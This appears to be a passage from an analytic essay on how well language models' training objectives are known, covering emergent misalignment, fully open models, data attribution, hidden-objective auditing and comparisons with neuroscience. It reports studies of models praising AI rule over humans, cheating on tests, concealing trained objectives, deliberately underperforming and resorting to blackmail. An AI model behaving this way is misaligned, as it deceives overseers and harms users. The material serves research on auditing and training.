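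In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. For example, it praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was lower on a broader set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, so 20% is not an estimate of the share of all conversations affected.

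*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one of Alibaba's Qwen coding models, and that it did not arise after fine-tuning on secure code. Fine-tuning on code in general was therefore not the cause. It also did not arise when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for an educational purpose, although the assistant's answers contained the same flawed code and only the requests differed. The fine-tuning loss is normally computed only on the answers, so a person who had read every token that counted towards it could not have told the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

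A set of 6,000 examples would be less than 0.3% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, so it could easily escape notice. But this comparison overstates the danger in one respect, because Betley and colleagues trained on the insecure code alone and at the very end. The same files might do much less if they were mixed into millions of ordinary examples or followed by further training. The experiment shows that a small dataset can change a model's behavior in areas the data doesn't cover, but not how often this happens in a developer's normal training. The goblins at OpenAI and the cheating models of MacDiarmid and colleagues are evidence that something similar happens with rewards, and subliminal learning shows that the dataset need not look suspicious.

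A defender of the pretraining explanation can still argue that the model learned about villains in pretraining, and that fine-tuning on insecure code only made it more likely to act like one. This explains why the misaligned answers so resemble those of evil computers in fiction, which the insecure code cannot explain. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* offers a related interpretation, in which narrow fine-tuning weakens the earlier safety training. Both accounts are plausible, but both require knowledge of the later training stages. If pretraining supplies both the villain and the helpful assistant, it can't explain why a particular model behaves like one rather than the other. If fine-tuning weakens the safety training, one has to know both what that training taught the model and what weakened it.

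Comparing models can help show how much the pretraining objective explains. Models from rival companies share the next-token loss and much of the public web, but differ in their later training. If they all perform poorly on improbable text, the shared loss and data are a plausible cause. Pretraining cannot explain a difference between two models that share all of it. For example, Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 from one checkpoint, with identical pretraining, so something else must explain why one showed less biased reasoning than the other.

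## Research on models whose training is documented

Outsiders know little about the training of GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, but they know nearly everything about the training of Olmo 3. A defender of the known-objective claim can therefore reply that the difficulty concerns a few commercial products, not language models in general. Just as biologists breed fruit flies to learn how genes work, scientists who want to explain a model's behaviour by its training can choose a model with public training records. This reply succeeds only if the records make good explanations possible and those explanations also apply to the models that most people use.

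### Grades of access

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines a *closed model* as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Its example is ChatGPT in a browser. With an open-weight model, a researcher also has the weights, the tokenizer, a full description of the architecture and enough code to compute the model's probabilities for any input. The paper names Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as examples of fully open models.

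Several larger or better documented releases followed in the autumn of 2026. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* accompanies a model with 16 billion weights, released with checkpoints from every major stage, including reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a release with all the training data, a checkpoint for each post-training stage and the preference pairs. The largest release is K2 Horizon, a family of six models from the Abu Dhabi institute IFM. Its biggest model has 375 billion weights, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

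Even a fully open model can depend on closed ones. Olmo 3, for example, was fine-tuned on answers written by closed models. According to the blog post *Open and Shut*, one of Olmo's collections of mathematical web pages also used annotations from Meta's Llama. Published code can also differ from the code that ran. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, counts a developer as providing access to its code even if the released code does not match the code used internally. Such a difference can change the objective, as faulty graders show.

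The claim that a model's training objective is known largely holds for networks that researchers train themselves, such as the small chess models whose final performance followed from their pretraining loss. Outsiders may have access to the training recipe for such a network but not its weights. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) documents experiments on language-model architectures, with public weights for 16 Transformers. For 48 runs of another type of model, only the recipes and results are public, so anyone who wants to examine those models must train them again. For explaining a model in terms of its training objective, the recipe alone can still be more useful than the weights alone, if someone can afford the training.

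### What scientists can infer from a closed model

Michaelov and colleagues identify three problems with research on closed models. One is the *versioning problem*, which is that a product can change while its name stays the same. Between March and June 2023, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60%. OpenAI has since withdrawn the GPT-3.5 versions used in that comparison, so nobody can repeat it. Explaining a model's answers by its training objective requires the training history of the version that gave them, and an outsider may not know which version that was.

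The *credit assignment problem* arises because a product contains more than a language model, so its behavior does not reflect the model's training alone. The product may add hidden instructions to the prompt, search the web, filter the answers or use an undisclosed method for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities. For example, OpenAI instructed GPT-5.5 in Codex to mention goblins less, so an outsider who counted mentions of goblins there would have measured the combined effect of the training and the instruction.

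The *information restriction problem* is that a closed model returns text, while many research questions are about probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher might want to know whether a model gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water", although neither is its first choice. Asking the model which word is better tests its ability to answer questions about sentences instead. Some developers provide a few probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no current closed model that provides them for tokens the user chooses. The pretraining loss is computed from these probabilities, so an outsider can't calculate a closed model's loss on even one chosen sentence.

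Their verdicts depend on what the researcher wants to infer.

| Purpose of the research | Is a closed model enough? | Is an open-weight model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a task | Yes | Yes |
| Produce solutions that people can check | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate a model | Only in principle | Yes |
| Compare models | Only in principle | Yes |
| Interpret a model from its behaviour | Only in principle | Yes |
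| Interpret a model's internal mechanism | No | Sometimes |

"Only in principle" means that the developer would first have to solve some of the three problems, for example by keeping fixed versions available. Mechanistic work requires access to a model's internal states, so it is impossible on a closed model. On an open-weight model, it sometimes also requires the training data or code.

The "Yes" that Michaelov and colleagues give for interpreting an open-weight model from its behaviour does not extend to explaining the model by its training. They write elsewhere in the paper that questions about the effect of training data often require the data, checkpoints or gradients as well, and that several training runs with different random starting points allow stronger conclusions. By that standard, weights alone are of little use for explaining a model's behaviour by its training objective.

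They also accept that research on how AI systems affect people should generally study the systems people use. Researchers can use Olmo to study why language models tend to flatter, but not why ChatGPT flattered its users in April 2025.

### Tracing answers to training text

When a model's whole training corpus is available, researchers can look up where the model's words occur in it. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for OLMo models in real time. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the system searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, from pretraining through reinforcement learning.

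Reading the whole corpus for every answer would be far too slow, so the system uses an index called a suffix array. The index lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that begins there, which puts all occurrences of a phrase next to one another. In a list of about 4.4 trillion positions, or $2^{42}$, a search that halves the remaining list at each step needs only about 42 comparisons to find a phrase.

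For each position in the answer, the system finds the longest passage starting there that occurs verbatim in the corpus. It discards passages that lie inside longer matches and keeps those made of the least common tokens, up to about one for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 450 tokens. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage, merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by how closely they match the prompt and answer as a whole. The slowest step took 4.5 seconds on average.

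In one example, OLMo answered a competition problem correctly and wrote out the step

$$\binom{10}{4} = \frac{10!}{4!\,(10-4)!} = 210$$

The same calculation appears verbatim in the post-training data. This narrows down where the model might have learned the step, which no one could do with a closed model. But OLMo might have produced it without that data, since pretraining corpora contain a lot of combinatorics. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a retrieved document as a cause of the answer.

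Verbatim matching also misses text that the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a preliminary test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source highly, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share.

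*Influence functions* come closer to measuring causes. They estimate how much a training document affected the model's answer to a particular question. The idea is clearest for a single small gradient step. Let $L_z$ be the loss on a document $z$ and $L_q$ the loss on the correct answer to a question $q$. A step on the document changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L_z$, and so changes the loss on the question by approximately

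$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_q\cdot\nabla L_z$$

If the gradients for the document and the question point in similar directions, training on the document helps with the question, even if the two share no phrases. Full influence functions also account for the curvature of the loss around the model's final weights.

Liu and colleagues thought this calculation would require too much computation for trillions of tokens. Matlin and Chakraborty of Georgia Tech made it feasible by sampling, according to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026). They took about 5.68 million of the 1.26 billion documents in Olmo 3's corpus, less than half a percent, spread over 576 categories, and estimated each category's influence on four benchmarks. Stories, customer-support threads and other writing about people had an unusually strong influence on questions about social situations.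 Knowledge of both social and natural science depended more on technical and expository writing.

The team tested part of this by making Olmo 3 "unlearn" the literature documents estimated to be most influential. Its score on the social questions fell further than when it unlearned random literature documents. Since both sets were literature, the difference supports the estimates. However, removing a document's effect from a finished model differs from training without it, because other documents might then have taught the model the same thing.

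### Changing the data and training again

*In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (2026) examines an unintended fault in Ai2's OLMo 2. The model complied with harmful requests more readily when the user added a harmless instruction about the format of the answer. Public checkpoints from before and after preference training made it possible to trace the fault to that stage.

*Probe-based data attribution*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes how the researchers next searched for the preference pairs responsible. They ranked the pairs by using a probe to look for a signal in the model's internal activity. They then removed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeated preference training from the fine-tuned checkpoint. In another run, they kept those pairs but swapped the chosen and rejected answers. A third run used the original data for comparison.

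Removing the pairs reduced harmful answers by 63%, and swapping them by 78%. The test had only 120 prompts, so the advantage of swapping is less certain than the finding that both changes helped. This is still a good objective-level explanation of an unexpected behaviour, because the researchers identified a part of the training objective, changed it and saw the behaviour change. They needed the data, the code and the right checkpoint to do this.

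Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* (2026) reports a similar fault in Olmo 3. Preference training on Ai2's data raised benchmark scores but made the model more likely to answer harmful requests. In some pairs, the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one did not. Ai2's rule of always preferring the larger model's answer may explain this. If the larger model complies with a dangerous request disguised as fiction and the smaller one declines, the rule selects the harmful answer.

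Goodfire's method predicts such changes from the data before a full training run, and it can find changes that nobody had thought to test for. Ai2 describes a cluster of fan-fiction prompts in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the nearby fish. Preference training made Olmo more willing to write these stories. A method that revealed such oddities, including ones like OpenAI's goblins, before users noticed them would be a real advance.

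Other attempts to remove a behaviour by removing data have mostly failed. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee looked for the fine-tuning examples behind various behaviours of Olmo, including bold formatting, a slightly liberal slant and telling users that their feelings are valid. They deleted the examples they found and trained the model again, but most of the behaviours hardly changed. Refusal was the main exception. Goodfire's two successes also concerned harmful requests, so they may overstate how much such experiments can explain.

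If a habit survives filtering, the deleted examples may still have helped cause it. Suppose, for illustration, that a habit's only cause is training on relevant examples, and that its strength after $n$ of them is $1-e^{-n/50}$. With 1,000 examples, the strength is almost 100%. If a filter removes 90% of them, 100 remain, and the strength is still $1-e^{-2}\approx 86\%$. Olmo may also have acquired some habits before fine-tuning, since its mid-training data already included instructions and written-out reasoning.

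In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) at Google DeepMind studied traits of a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a tendency to resort to blackmail in a contrived test. The model had largely inherited both from the teacher model that wrote its fine-tuning answers. For certain small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the answers removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

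One plausible explanation is that the rest of the data still carries the original teacher's traits, while answers from another teacher counteract them. The OLMo 2 result fits this, because swapping the labels reduced the fault more than removal did. But Engels and Nanda say they don't know which examples, or which features of them, transmit the traits. Full access lets researchers test any cause they think of, but they may not think of the right one.

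### Looking for an objective that someone else put there

In these experiments, researchers started from a behaviour and searched for its cause in the data. An *auditing game* tests whether people can discover what a model was trained to do when only the experimenters know. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a model they had trained to pursue a reward-hacking objective and to conceal it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without being told what to look for, and three found the objective.

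Three of the four teams found the hidden objective, which shows that discovery is possible, but four teams and one model are too few to estimate how often it would succeed. In another game that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, some models deliberately underperformed on tests, and access to the models' answers alone was not enough to identify which ones. Games with human teams are also hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

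Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent and the single model with 56. They started from Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with 70 billion weights, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half the copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using a milder method for half and a stronger one for the rest. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

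With an ordinary chat interface, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second model to write many fragments of text, which the audited model then continued outside the chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity, which require the weights, did worse. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession, but lowered it by nearly 4 points where that training was stronger.

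Access to the weights therefore helped less in these audits than a good way of prompting. That may change as tools and agents improve. The agent often failed to use the evidence it had. For example, one tool showed it features about the format of programming problems, but the agent did not work out that the model was cheating on programming tests.

No set of tools included the training data, so the benchmark cannot measure how much the data would help an auditor. Still, some of the best results came from recovering traces of it. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had it write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then varied the user's stated employer and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations, depending on how the model had learned it.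 Anyone with the training conversations could have noticed the same pattern by reading a few of them.

Implanted behaviours are probably easier to find than accidental ones. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's internal activity, which simple tools can use to identify the subject. A habit that develops gradually over several stages of training may not leave such a concentrated trace. In AuditBench, success also depended strongly on how a behaviour was trained. Average success across the tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group of models to 22.2% for the hardest, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which group most resembles future frontier models.

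### From documented models to frontier models

Findings are hard to transfer between models partly because the models differ in size. In November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, five small models with the same architecture and recipe, to give researchers a more modern alternative to the Pythia models of 2023. Researchers can use such a suite to check whether an effect grows or shrinks as models get larger. But the Olmicro models range only from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, a factor of about 10. The largest K2 Horizon model is about 140 times as big as the largest Olmicro model, so a trend measured across the suite would have to continue beyond it for more than twice the measured range, on a logarithmic scale, to reach that size. Researchers can check some of these trends directly on K2 Horizon, although few outsiders could afford to retrain a model of that size with one dataset removed.

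A problem found in small models may also occur in larger ones, even if the remedy does not work there. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (2026) describes experiments in which Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file of answers they were not supposed to open. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught them to open it almost every time. Frontier developers have found similar cheating in their own models. Goodfire's remedy uses signals from inside the model as part of the reward, but the company had tested it only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Thomas Fel, one of the researchers, expects it to work better on larger models because he thinks their internal signals should be cleaner.

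Differences in training are harder to study than differences in size. Outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning OpenAI's models receive. If a behaviour appears only after much more reinforcement learning than Olmo 3 had, or only in training environments that one company owns, current open models may not show it. Failing to find a behaviour in Olmo is therefore weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra lacks it. A fault found in Olmo, such as preference pairs that weaken refusals, gives other developers a stronger reason to look for the same fault, but doesn't establish that they have it.

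Reinforcement learning may matter less for some of these questions than expected. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a version of Gemini that had only been pretrained and trained it on Gemini's fine-tuning data alone. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant traits seemed to come from these two stages combined. If the same were true of other frontier models, open models with well-documented fine-tuning would be better substitutes than one would expect from their modest reinforcement learning. The team does not claim that the result holds for other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

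Engels and Nanda conducted one of the few direct tests of transfer between a documented model and a frontier one. They used Olmo's fine-tuning prompts to investigate traits they had seen in Gemini. This worked for date confusion and blackmail, which depended mainly on the teacher. It worked less well for a tendency to express negative emotion, on which changing the teacher had a smaller effect. They suggest that Olmo's prompts may contain too little information about how a model should behave in the relevant situations. Checking this would require comparing those prompts with Gemini's, which only Google can do.

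## Whether the brain's objectives are any better known

Google could make that comparison because it has both sets of prompts. Nobody has a record of everything a child has seen and heard, or of the signals that determined what the child's brain learned from it. When neuroscientists call a network's objective known, they usually mean that it is better known than a brain's. How far that is true of a frontier language model depends on how much neuroscientists have learned about brains and on who is studying the model.

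### Three hypotheses about the brain

Marblestone and colleagues divided the idea that the brain optimises something into three hypotheses. The first is that the brain optimises cost functions, or losses, meaning that neurons in a brain area change their connections to get better at whatever the cost function defines as their job. The second is that cost functions differ between areas and change as the animal grows. One area might reduce errors of movement while another reduces surprise at visual input, and an infant might learn about simple visual contrasts before faces. The third is that the brain optimises within an architecture already suited to particular problems, such as storing memories or routing information.

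The first hypothesis could easily be empty, because one can describe almost anything as optimisation. Physicists, for example, describe the path of a thrown stone as minimising a quantity called action. Marblestone and colleagues therefore make the more specific claim that the brain has mechanisms for working out how much each neuron contributed to an overall result, and others that specify which cost function applies.

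Some of their evidence comes from behaviour, since people's movements come close to minimising energy use and the risk of injury. The rest mostly shows that a brain could follow a gradient approximately, without showing that it does. Simulated networks that send errors back through random connections learn nearly as well on a variety of tasks as networks trained with backpropagation, the usual way of calculating gradients in a network with many layers, which many researchers once believed neurons could not carry out. There may now be more direct evidence, as the blog post *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) mentions a paper by Francioni and colleagues on "vectorized instructive signals" in the branches of cortical neurons. A vectorised signal would give different neurons different corrections, as backpropagation does, instead of sending them all one score.

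The evidence for changing cost functions comes partly from animals. Indigo buntings memorise the constellations before they leave the nest and later navigate by them. Human babies are drawn from birth to patterns such as two dots above a line, which could help a later system find faces to learn from. Ullman and colleagues built a computer model that learns to recognise hands in a similar way. A simple rule picks out things that move other objects, and the model learns from these examples what hands look like. In 2016, researchers were still studying whether children learn this way.

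Marblestone and colleagues say it is "far from established" which processes in the brain come from optimising cost functions, which from other kinds of self-organisation and which from genes.

### Why cost functions are hard to identify

One of the tests they propose would look at learning itself. Let $w$ stand for the strengths of an animal's synapses and $v(w)$ for the rate at which learning changes them. If learning follows the gradient of a cost $C$, then $v = -\nabla C$, and for any two synapses $i$ and $j$

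$$\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial w_j} = -\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = \frac{\partial v_j}{\partial w_i}$$

Learning that follows the gradient of a cost function has a symmetry. If slightly strengthening one synapse speeds up learning at another, slightly strengthening the second speeds up learning at the first by the same amount. Without this symmetry, learning has a rotational part that no cost function can produce. The symmetry is exact only if all synapses learn at the same rate, so Marblestone and colleagues require only that the rotational part be weak. In 2016, nobody could monitor enough synapses to test for this.

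Even if the brain passed this test, the cost function would still be mixed up with the data. Marblestone and colleagues point out that two areas may differ because they receive different inputs and not because they optimise different things. Suppose that a brain area learns to predict an event and settles on a probability of 0.8. The event might happen 80% of the time, with an ordinary cross-entropy as the cost. But it might also happen only a share $q = 0.3$ of the time, with a cost function that counts a failure to expect it $k$ times as heavily:

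$$L(p) = -k\,q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{kq}{kq + 1 - q}$$

With $k \approx 9.3$, the best value of $p$ is again 0.8, so someone who can see only the finished brain area cannot tell the two cases apart. For a language model, anyone with the training corpus can count how often the event occurs.

Researchers can compare recorded brain activity with networks trained on candidate objectives, but, as already noted, quite different objectives can fit almost equally well. One study recorded the brain activity of people who spoke only English while they listened to podcasts. Networks trained to predict the next word and networks trained to translate German into English predicted the recordings equally well, although the listeners were very unlikely to have been translating from German. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), a review of what neuroscience could contribute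 to making AI safe, adds that vision scores on Brain-Score, a benchmark for comparing networks with brains, had hardly changed in six years.

More is known about rewards. Dopamine neurons fire more when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse. In the standard model, the signal after moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ is

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

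where $r$ is the reward, $V$ is the total future reward the animal expects, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, it may be possible to work backwards from recordings of $\delta$ to $r$. But this also requires a measurement of $V$. Take any function $\Phi$ of the situation, and suppose that the reward is really $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ and the animal expects $V - \Phi$. All the terms in $\Phi$ cancel, and $\delta$ is exactly the same. Infinitely many reward functions therefore fit one set of dopamine recordings.

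The brain's rewards also differ from those in the textbook model. Food, water, sleep and affection are all rewarding, but their value depends on the state of the body. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty person and stops being rewarding once they have drunk enough. A grader for maths problems, by contrast, gives a correct answer the same score the thousandth time as the first. Rewards also change over a lifetime, so a measurement from a child may not apply to the adult.

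Songbirds are the best-understood case. A young bird memorises its tutor's song and compares its own singing with that memory within milliseconds. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when the song sounds better than expected and fire less when it sounds worse. Researchers can record this signal while the bird practises, whereas the public cannot see any of the scores that a grader gave GPT-6 Astra.

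### Evolution, development and learning

Evolution and lifetime learning differ from each other far more than a language model's pretraining and post-training do. Evolution selects among whole organisms without using a gradient, and it changes genes rather than synapses. Lillicrap and Kording put the upper limit on the information in human DNA at 6 billion bits, most of which has nothing to do with the brain. Since the human brain has about 100 trillion connections, the genome could supply at most about one bit for every 17,000 of them. This is too little to specify a finished brain, so evolution can only pass on instructions for building one that learns.

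Development carries out those instructions and already responds to the surroundings, but it isn't clear that it optimizes any objective. Learning during life then changes the synapses, but the next generation does not inherit those changes, whereas a language model keeps its weights from one training stage to the next. The closest parallel to evolution in AI development is probably the way developers select training recipes and candidate models by benchmark scores and informal tests, as at Ai2. They also keep what works without calculating a gradient for the choice.

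The brain's cost functions more closely resemble reward models. Marblestone and colleagues write that any cost function in the brain must come from a neural network, which the genome shapes and learning may shape further. A reward model is also a neural network shaped by training, but a developer can freeze it, copy it and use it to score any answer, which no one can do with the circuits behind a person's sense of reward.

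The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes is more hopeful about finding the brain's objective. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, he proposes that all human goals ultimately come from relatively simple, genetically fixed circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and that roughly 96% of the brain learns from scratch. If he is right, the brain's objective has a fairly short description, much as a network has a short training program. Nobody has yet worked out that description, and even with it, a particular adult's learned goals would remain unknown, as a language model's do. It is still an open question, for example, how a wish for food and company gives rise to a wish for money.

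### Item by item

The table compares what researchers have for brains and for three kinds of artificial network. For closed models, it lists outsiders and the developer separately. The brain entries mostly reflect research as of 2024.

| | Brain | Network the researcher trains | Fully open language model | Closed frontier model: outsider | Closed frontier model: developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
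| Objective | Hypotheses, and recordings of some reward signals | Written in the researcher's code | Published code, with some learned graders | General form of the pretraining loss, few details of later stages | Code and scores, if logged |
| Data | Partial records of experience | Complete | Published, though closed models wrote some of it | Broad categories | Files too large for anyone to read |
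| Learning rule | Several candidates | Known | Known | Presumably gradient descent, with unknown settings | Known |
| Architecture | Main regions and many cell types | Known | Known | Few details | Known |
| Connections or weights | Complete wiring diagrams for a worm and a fly, not for any mammal | All weights | All weights | None | All weights |
| Repeating the training | Impossible for an individual | Usually cheap | Possible but expensive | Impossible | Possible but very expensive |
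| Intervening | Limited stimulation and silencing of neurons | Any change | Any change | Mostly changes to the prompt | Any change |

A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect but not how strongly, so even for the fly we have less than the equivalent of a network's weights. Biologists can raise many animals of an inbred strain in controlled surroundings, which comes a little closer to repeating the training than the table suggests, although each animal still grows a different brain.

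A closed frontier model is in some ways less accessible to an outsider than a fly's brain is to a biologist. The biologist can look up the fly's wiring and switch off chosen neurons, while the outsider cannot observe a single unit of GPT-6 Astra. But the outsider has other advantages, since people designed the model and speak the language it was trained on, and anyone can ask it thousands of questions.

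### Does secrecy change which methods apply?

One could respond that artificial networks still have a large advantage over brains, because records of their training exist and developers can repeat the training. OpenAI, for example, used stored training answers to trace the goblins to one reward. Neuroscientists have no such archive for any animal. They can record a songbird's dopamine neurons today, but they cannot go back to the practice sessions they missed. The table supports this position for developers and for anyone who studies a fully open model, but an outsider studying a closed model gains nothing from records that stay inside the company.

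The opposite response starts from the lack of records. Lillicrap and Kording advise studying a network through the recipe that produced it, which is a reason to skip the neuroscientist's slower methods of recording and perturbing. This reason is weaker if the recipe of a frontier model is partly unknown. One could then argue that the model has become more like a brain, and that neuroscience methods suit it better than they suited an ImageNet network.

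Lindsay comes closest to this argument but does not make it. She proposes testing neuroscience's analysis tools on artificial networks, and considers it an advantage that researchers don't know how a trained network works. Knowing the answer beforehand could lead them to the right result and make a poor tool look good. Without it, they have to check a tool's findings by experiment. In her example, a network learns to recognise handwritten digits in noisy images, and a tool supposedly separates the activity related to noise from the activity related to the digit. If it does, removing the noise-related activity should improve the network's accuracy.

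Lindsay values ignorance of the network's algorithm, not of its objective. In the digit example, the experimenter chose the task and so knows what should improve. Hiding the objective would make the check harder, because the experimenter would no longer know which change in behaviour to predict. Checking also requires changing the network's activity, and outsiders can't do that to a closed model. They are left mostly with the methods of psychology, such as asking questions and varying the wording, rather than those of systems neuroscience.

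If OpenAI published all of Astra's training records, outsiders would know more about the model, but its weights would not change. Publication would also not affect whether a neuroscience method applies to Astra, which by Lindsay's standard depends on whether the network's activity meets the method's assumptions, for example about noise or timing. Some people doubt that neuroscience tools will work on artificial networks because brains evolved and probably learn by local rules. Lindsay treats this as an empirical question, which researchers could study by training networks with more brain-like rules. Secrecy makes neuroscience methods more necessary for frontier models, because outsiders cannot consult the training records instead, but it does not make the methods more likely to succeed.

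The argument is stronger when it rests on resemblances that would remain after full disclosure. Marblestone and colleagues propose that brains learn from several objectives at different times, some of them computed by other networks, and frontier models do too. Methods for separating such objectives in an animal might also help with a model. But Marblestone and colleagues picture different brain areas optimising different things at once, whereas a stage of language-model training typically applies one combined objective to the whole network.

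A third response is that not knowing the objective harms only explanations that appeal to it, and researchers can still study the weights. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why an artificial network is easier to study than a brain. Researchers have full access to its units and weights, and they can share exactly the same network with colleagues. In one image network, for example, the author and his collaborators all know a particular unit as a car detector. None of these advantages depends on knowing how the network was trained. Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* likewise compares the work to reverse engineering a compiled computer program, which an engineer can do without the original source code.

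This is right about what a unit or circuit does, but less so about why the network has it. Someone could identify a dog detector in a network trained on ImageNet without ever seeing the dataset. To explain why the network has so many dog detectors, it helps to know that more than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are dog breeds. Similarly, researchers with Astra's weights might find a circuit that makes it mention goblins, but they would not learn from the circuit alone that a reward for playfulness had produced it. Even with all the weights, researchers may not understand the mechanism, as the mixed results of the weight-based tools in AuditBench suggest.

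The third response also applies only to people who have the weights. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, told neuroscientists at the Cosyne conference in 2026 that language models are easier to study than brains, and asked for their help. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?*, written by someone who was in the audience, agrees that they are easier, since researchers can read, freeze and reset the weights. Anthropic's staff can do this with Claude, but most of the neuroscientists listening would have to use an open-weight model.
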